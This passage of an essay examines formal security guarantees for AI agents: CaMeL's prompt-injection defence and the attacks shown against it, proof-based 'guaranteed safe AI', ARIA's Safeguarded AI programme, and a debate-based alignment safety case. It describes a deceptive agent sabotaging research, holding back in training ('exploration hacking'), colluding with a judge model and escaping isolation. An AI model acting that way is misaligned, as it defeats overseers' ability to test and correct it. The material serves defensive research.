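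Auditors should also be free to publish. Symbolic Software could announce the faults in libcrux because the code was public and Cryspen could not veto the announcement. Cryspen then fixed the signature check. An auditor who needs the client's permission may find the same fault and see it stay "Open". Immediate publication can help attackers, so a delay for repairs is reasonable, but it should end on a fixed date that the client cannot postpone.

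## How the argument applies to AI agents and AI alignment

The email assistant is imaginary, but engineers have built similar agents. One leading design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced at Google DeepMind in 2025. It limits what an attacker can do with a prompt injection, even one that completely fools a language model.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL divides an agent's work between two language models and a conventional program, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a discussion channel and send him the time of a meeting. The work then goes as follows:

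1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the messages. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the text there.
2. Conventional software, the interpreter, runs this program and makes all the tool calls.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the messages to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against written policies and allows or refuses the call.

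If a message in the channel contains an instruction to send the company's accounts to a stranger, the second model may obey it, but that model can only return a wrong value for Bob's address. The planning model never sees the message, so the attacker can't add a step to the program. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can follow only a plan fixed by the user's request and other trusted information. Developers don't need to know how easily the second model is fooled, because the property holds regardless.

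The attacker can still change the data in a permitted step, such as the message's destination address, and only the policies protect against that.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks and prompt injections. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to systems where one agent delegates work to others. Across five language models, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent.

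For the strongest models, however, such tests show little about what the guarantee adds. Even without CaMeL, none of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because adaptive attackers have beaten every frontier model in a large public competition. The case for CaMeL therefore depends mostly on attacks that are not in the benchmark.

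### What the guarantee costs

An agent that fixes its plan in advance can't add a step when it reads something unexpected. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL, which works this way, on 112 tasks about industrial equipment. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

These tests ran without any policies. The 21.6-point loss therefore came from enforcing control-flow integrity alone, and an attacker could still have changed an address.

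Policies can reduce task completion much more. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. It completed the task in 32 of 48 runs with the policies off and 18 of 48 with them on. With so few tasks, each of these rates has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points. But the drop has an obvious cause. Some of the tasks require the agent to act on information from an untrusted file, which strict policies forbid. A policy against untrusted recipients would likewise block the requested message to Bob, because his address comes from a channel where anyone can write.

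An operator whose agent keeps refusing useful work may switch the policies off, which makes a premise of the guarantee false. Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, compromises by letting its planning model "endorse" certain data in advance for use in a sensitive step. Randori completed 36 of the 48 runs with its checks on.

The drawbacks are greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Such an agent normally looks again after every click, but a planning model that can't see the screen has to anticipate whatever might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that plans for these tasks averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo. The paper's design kept at most 57 percent of the performance of frontier models.

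### Premises about the interpreter

The interpreter corresponds to the email assistant's enforcing program, and the premise that it tracks data correctly turned out to be false. Garby and colleagues give an example based on a leak that computer scientists have known since the 1970s. Suppose an agent may not reveal a customer's bank balance, and its program sets two variables, $t$ and $r$, to "true" before taking these steps:

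1. If the balance is above a threshold, set $t$ to "false".
2. If $t$ is still "true", set $r$ to "false".
3. If $r$ is still "true", send an email to the attacker.

If the balance is high, the first step changes $t$, and the interpreter labels $t$ secret. The program then skips the second step, so $r$ stays "true" and never gets a secret label, and the interpreter allows the email. If the balance is low, $r$ becomes "false" and no email goes out. The attacker therefore learns whether the balance is high, which the policy forbids.

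A planning model that has read nothing untrusted is unlikely to write such a program, but the policies exist partly to limit the damage from a bad plan. Garby and colleagues also found a leak outside the interpreter. When a policy blocks a run, an ordinary loop starts another one, and nothing tracks what the failure reveals. An attacker could repeat this to extract a secret one bit at a time.

People can test this premise, and further proof can mostly remove it. Garby and colleagues built a new interpreter and proved in Lean that secret or untrusted data cannot influence what an observer sees, except through endorsements or through whether a run finishes. The theorem applies directly to the program that calls the language model, so there is no separate mathematical description of the interpreter that could differ from the real one. The defenders of formal guarantees are right about this premise,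 because the proof has reduced the doubt.

### Premises about who is speaking

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a different gap when agents call other agents. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications. It got the applications from a database agent, summarised them and passed the summary to a messaging agent. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The coordinating and database agents handled it as untrusted data, but the messaging agent received it as part of its own instructions, so its planning model read it and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

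Each agent followed a plan fixed by the instructions it received, so each one's guarantee held. The false premise was that an agent's instructions come from someone it can trust. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every system of this kind with at least two agents and one untrusted source has this gap. Their repair sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this repair, no attack in their benchmark succeeded, and the two strongest models' completion rate on the industrial tasks was only 0.85 percentage points lower than with ordinary CaMeL. The repaired system still uses CaMeL's interpreter, including its flawed tracking.

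Even a theorem meant to cover every language model can include an assumption about the model. Dongol considers a monitoring program that permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol proves that injections then reveal only what the agent's own plan could have revealed. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the model's timing doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers. Dongol leaves models that break the timing assumption to future work. The theorem also excludes agents that choose each step as they go, because they have no fixed plan to compare against.

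### Premises about policy and meaning

Once a proof covers the interpreter, most of the remaining uncertainty for agents with well-defined tools is about the labels and policies. Attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs against Randori. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori had endorsed the data, so the payment went through. Tracking where data comes from can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one in the same file. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that precise policies can stop such attacks but that complete ones are hard to write.

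Users and developers can test policies on concrete cases, and *CaMeLoT* adds a way to check a plan against those policies before it runs. For example, a security team may require approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the agent's program into a diagram of all the paths it could take, and a tool searches for one that disconnects a computer without approval. If the tool finds such a path, the planning model can use it to repair the plan. A language model can also turn a user's request into formal requirements, which saves effort but adds the assumption that the translation is correct.

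Nobody can write such policies for agents that operate a screen, because the same click could close a window or open a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues describe an attack in which an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The agent's plan has a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement. The attacker chooses which part of the plan runs without adding anything to it.

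Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against this to be probabilistic. They tried two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm what the first one saw, and built attacks aimed at the weaknesses of each. The guarantee about the plan still holds, but most of the doubt is about whether a model can be fooled by what it sees. CaMeL was designed to avoid depending on whether a model can be fooled, so for these agents the critics are largely right that the risk has moved.

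### Certificates about a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach, guaranteed safe AI, in 2024. It has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the actions meet the specification in the world model. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.

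Ammann calls the evidence that a system meets its specification a certificate. One kind gives every state $s$ of the system a danger score $V(s)$, which is never negative. Let $s_0$ be the starting state and $s_t$ the state after $t$ steps. The certificate shows that:

$$V(s) \ge 1 \text{ in every unsafe state}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t] \le V(s_t)$$

Under the second condition, the expected score never rises, so the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most $V(s_0)$.

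For example, suppose a tank overflows at level 10. In the world model, the level is equally likely to rise or fall by one each minute, and the system shuts down safely if the tank empties. Let the danger score be the level divided by 10. The score reaches 1 when the tank overflows, and its expected value never changes. A tank that starts at level 1 therefore has at most a 10 percent chance of overflowing.

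Finding a good score for a complicated system can be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so an AI system can do the searching.

However, the checker calculates the expected score from the world model. If the real tank's level rises 60 percent of the time, the chance of an overflow is 34 percent. The certificate would still pass, because its proof is correct for the tank in the model.

### Closed and open settings

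The doubt about the tank's world model is easy to reduce. An engineer can record the level for a week and correct the model if the level rises more often than it predicts. The same few quantities matter every time, and past levels predict future ones reasonably well unless someone changes the pump.

A world model for an AI system that advises a government or runs a company would have to include how people respond to the system. Many of the important events happen only once, and people change their behaviour when they learn what the system does, so there may be no set of past cases from which to estimate the model's error.

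Searching for a plan can make this worse. If an AI system tries millions of plans until one passes the check, it may well find one that passes only because the world model is wrong, and that plan may depend on exactly the part of the model that nobody has tested. Similarly, a planner that keeps proposing actions eventually gets one past an imperfect monitor.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a verified program on a well-tested processor carries 0.1 percent doubt about the world model and 1 percent about the specification. The world model then accounts for about 9 percent of the total doubt. If the figures for an AI system that manages a company are 30 and 5 percent, the world model accounts for about 86 percent, and a better proof would hardly change the total. Loosening the model until it is sound helps only if some useful specification can still be proved from it.

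### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas may be Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the British research agency ARIA. The original 2024 plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would assess the consequences of another system's actions and keep them within agreed limits. The programme was to end with a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain.

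ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has since changed direction. ARIA cancelled the part meant to train machine-learning models and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who directs the programme, explained in a revised plan in May 2026 that AI had progressed faster than expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the budget as £59 million and the aim as using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems.

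The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027. In May 2026 the tools were fully funded, but ARIA had not yet allocated all the money for applications. In Ammann's plan, the programme's demonstrations are still to come. The precedent it cites is HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. That is good evidence for verified software, but it does not show that anyone can model the effects of a general-purpose AI system on the world.

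Cybersecurity is one of the more closed domains, so the new direction somewhat supports Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that advocates rely on closed domains to show that guarantees are feasible. But Ammann does not report that world models proved too hard, and the programme still plans to move on to power grids, transport and medical devices. ARIA has also asked its theory teams to find ways to soundly overapproximate a wide range of domains.

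Ammann suggests that verification of scientific models of epidemics, the climate and the economy may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Smith thought consistency was all a proof could show. A consistent model of an epidemic would still be useful, because researchers could see its assumptions and where it disagrees with another model, but it would not guarantee that a policy based on it was safe.

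Ammann also agrees with the critics about where doubt remains. As proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds tools for finding hidden assumptions and showing reviewers the unexpected consequences of a specification. It also funds research on how the people affected by a system could help decide which risks are acceptable. The tools may help reviewers check specifications, but a specification doesn't show whether the world model is true.

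### A safety case based on debate

CaMeL and guaranteed safe AI put checks around an AI system. An alignment safety case is instead an argument that the system itself will not choose to cause serious harm, although it could. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They consider the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. Most of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

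The agent is slightly better than people at its work, so people can't easily tell whether its answers are right. The developers therefore train it through debates. One AI system breaks an answer into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A model that imitates human judges decides whether the smallest claims are true, and the training rewards the debaters based on those decisions. The developers hope honest answers will win because a strong opponent can expose false ones.

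After training, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours and produce something like a research paper, after which the developers reset everything. They also keep training the agent through debates about its actions. The safety case has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
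3. Continued training keeps this fraction below a limit $\varepsilon$ while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with that error rate can't do unacceptable harm.

The last claim holds only when a few mistakes do little damage. If one decision can cost at most $\rho$, and the developers retrain the agent after every $k$ decisions, the loss before the next retraining is at most $\rho k$. If $\rho$ is £1,000 and $k$ is 100, the loss is at most £100,000. If a single decision could cause a catastrophe, the formula gives no useful limit.

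Buhl and colleagues argue that effective sabotage would take many bad actions, and they calculate how many to expect in one run. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions per run, 0.1 percent of them are bad on average, and sabotage requires 50 bad actions. The average run then has 10. If bad actions were independent, a run would almost never have 50. But a deceptive agent could take 50 in one run out of five and none in the others, and still average 10. Limiting the average error rate to 0.1 percent therefore allows sabotage in up to 20 percent of runs, so the safety case needs a limit on bad actions in each run or evidence that errors don't cluster.

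The claim also depends on the data centre being isolated. Inspectors can check this, but they have to do so before each run, as Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests showed.

### Testing a system that may hold back

An obvious way to test an agent's honesty is to give it questions with known answers, or chances to cheat, and see what it does. Passing is weak evidence of honesty if a dishonest agent can recognise the tests. More tests of the same kind may not help, because the agent can recognise those too.

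Some of the premises in the debate case are easier to test than honesty. The claim that the debate rules favour true answers is partly mathematical, so people can try to prove it. One known problem is that a debater may give an argument with a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues expect a new set of rules to stop this from being a winning strategy if small changes in the judges' estimates don't change the overall answer. They have no evidence yet that this condition holds and leave its place in the safety case blank.

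Researchers can also test human judges on mathematical questions with known answers, although people who judge mathematics well may judge research plans badly. Buhl and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, debate improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information the judges lacked. So far, it has not done so when the judges had as much information as the debaters, or nearly as much.

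The hardest premise to support is that the agent tries its best during training. Training can strengthen only behaviour that the agent produces. If the agent avoids every argument that would expose something it is hiding, training never rewards those arguments. Its scores then level off, as they would if it had learned to play as well as possible. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody currently knows how to rule it out reliably.

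They argue that this is still a better question than whether an agent is scheming, because it is more clearly defined. Researchers only have to find out whether the agent could have earned much more reward than it did. One proposed test freezes the first debater and trains the second to beat it. If the first debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that it wasn't holding back.

This test assumes that the second debater tries its best. Both debaters are part of the system whose safety is in doubt, so both may hold back, and the result would look reassuring. Researchers could check a test by training some models to hold back and counting how many the test detects. Like errors planted in a list of premises, these artificial cases may be easier to detect than real ones. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that researchers will need new methods that examine a model's internal workings and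 not just its behaviour.

A deceptive agent could also make all four claims false at once. It could hold back in training, and a deceptive judge model could help it by misrepresenting human opinion. Once in use, the agent could change its behaviour and coordinate its remaining errors. Anyone who has little doubt about each claim must already be fairly confident that the system isn't deceptive, which is close to what the safety case is meant to establish. This is a serious case of relocation, but a reliable test for exploration hacking would do much to solve it, because the test would not depend on the agent being honest.

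*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers for tending to use safety cases to justify a system after building it, whereas engineers in established industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism applies only partly to the debate case, which includes training during use and names three ways the agent could cause harm. But Buhl and colleagues work through only the first, research sabotage, and leave malicious code and escape from the data centre to be covered by similar arguments.

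Buhl and colleagues do not claim to have reduced the risk yet. They write that the argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that the most dangerous systems probably won't meet its condition that mistakes do little damage. They hope that a less dangerous system could meet that condition and help with alignment research. The gaps in the safety case have been useful for planning research, and the alignment part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda grew out of the safety case.
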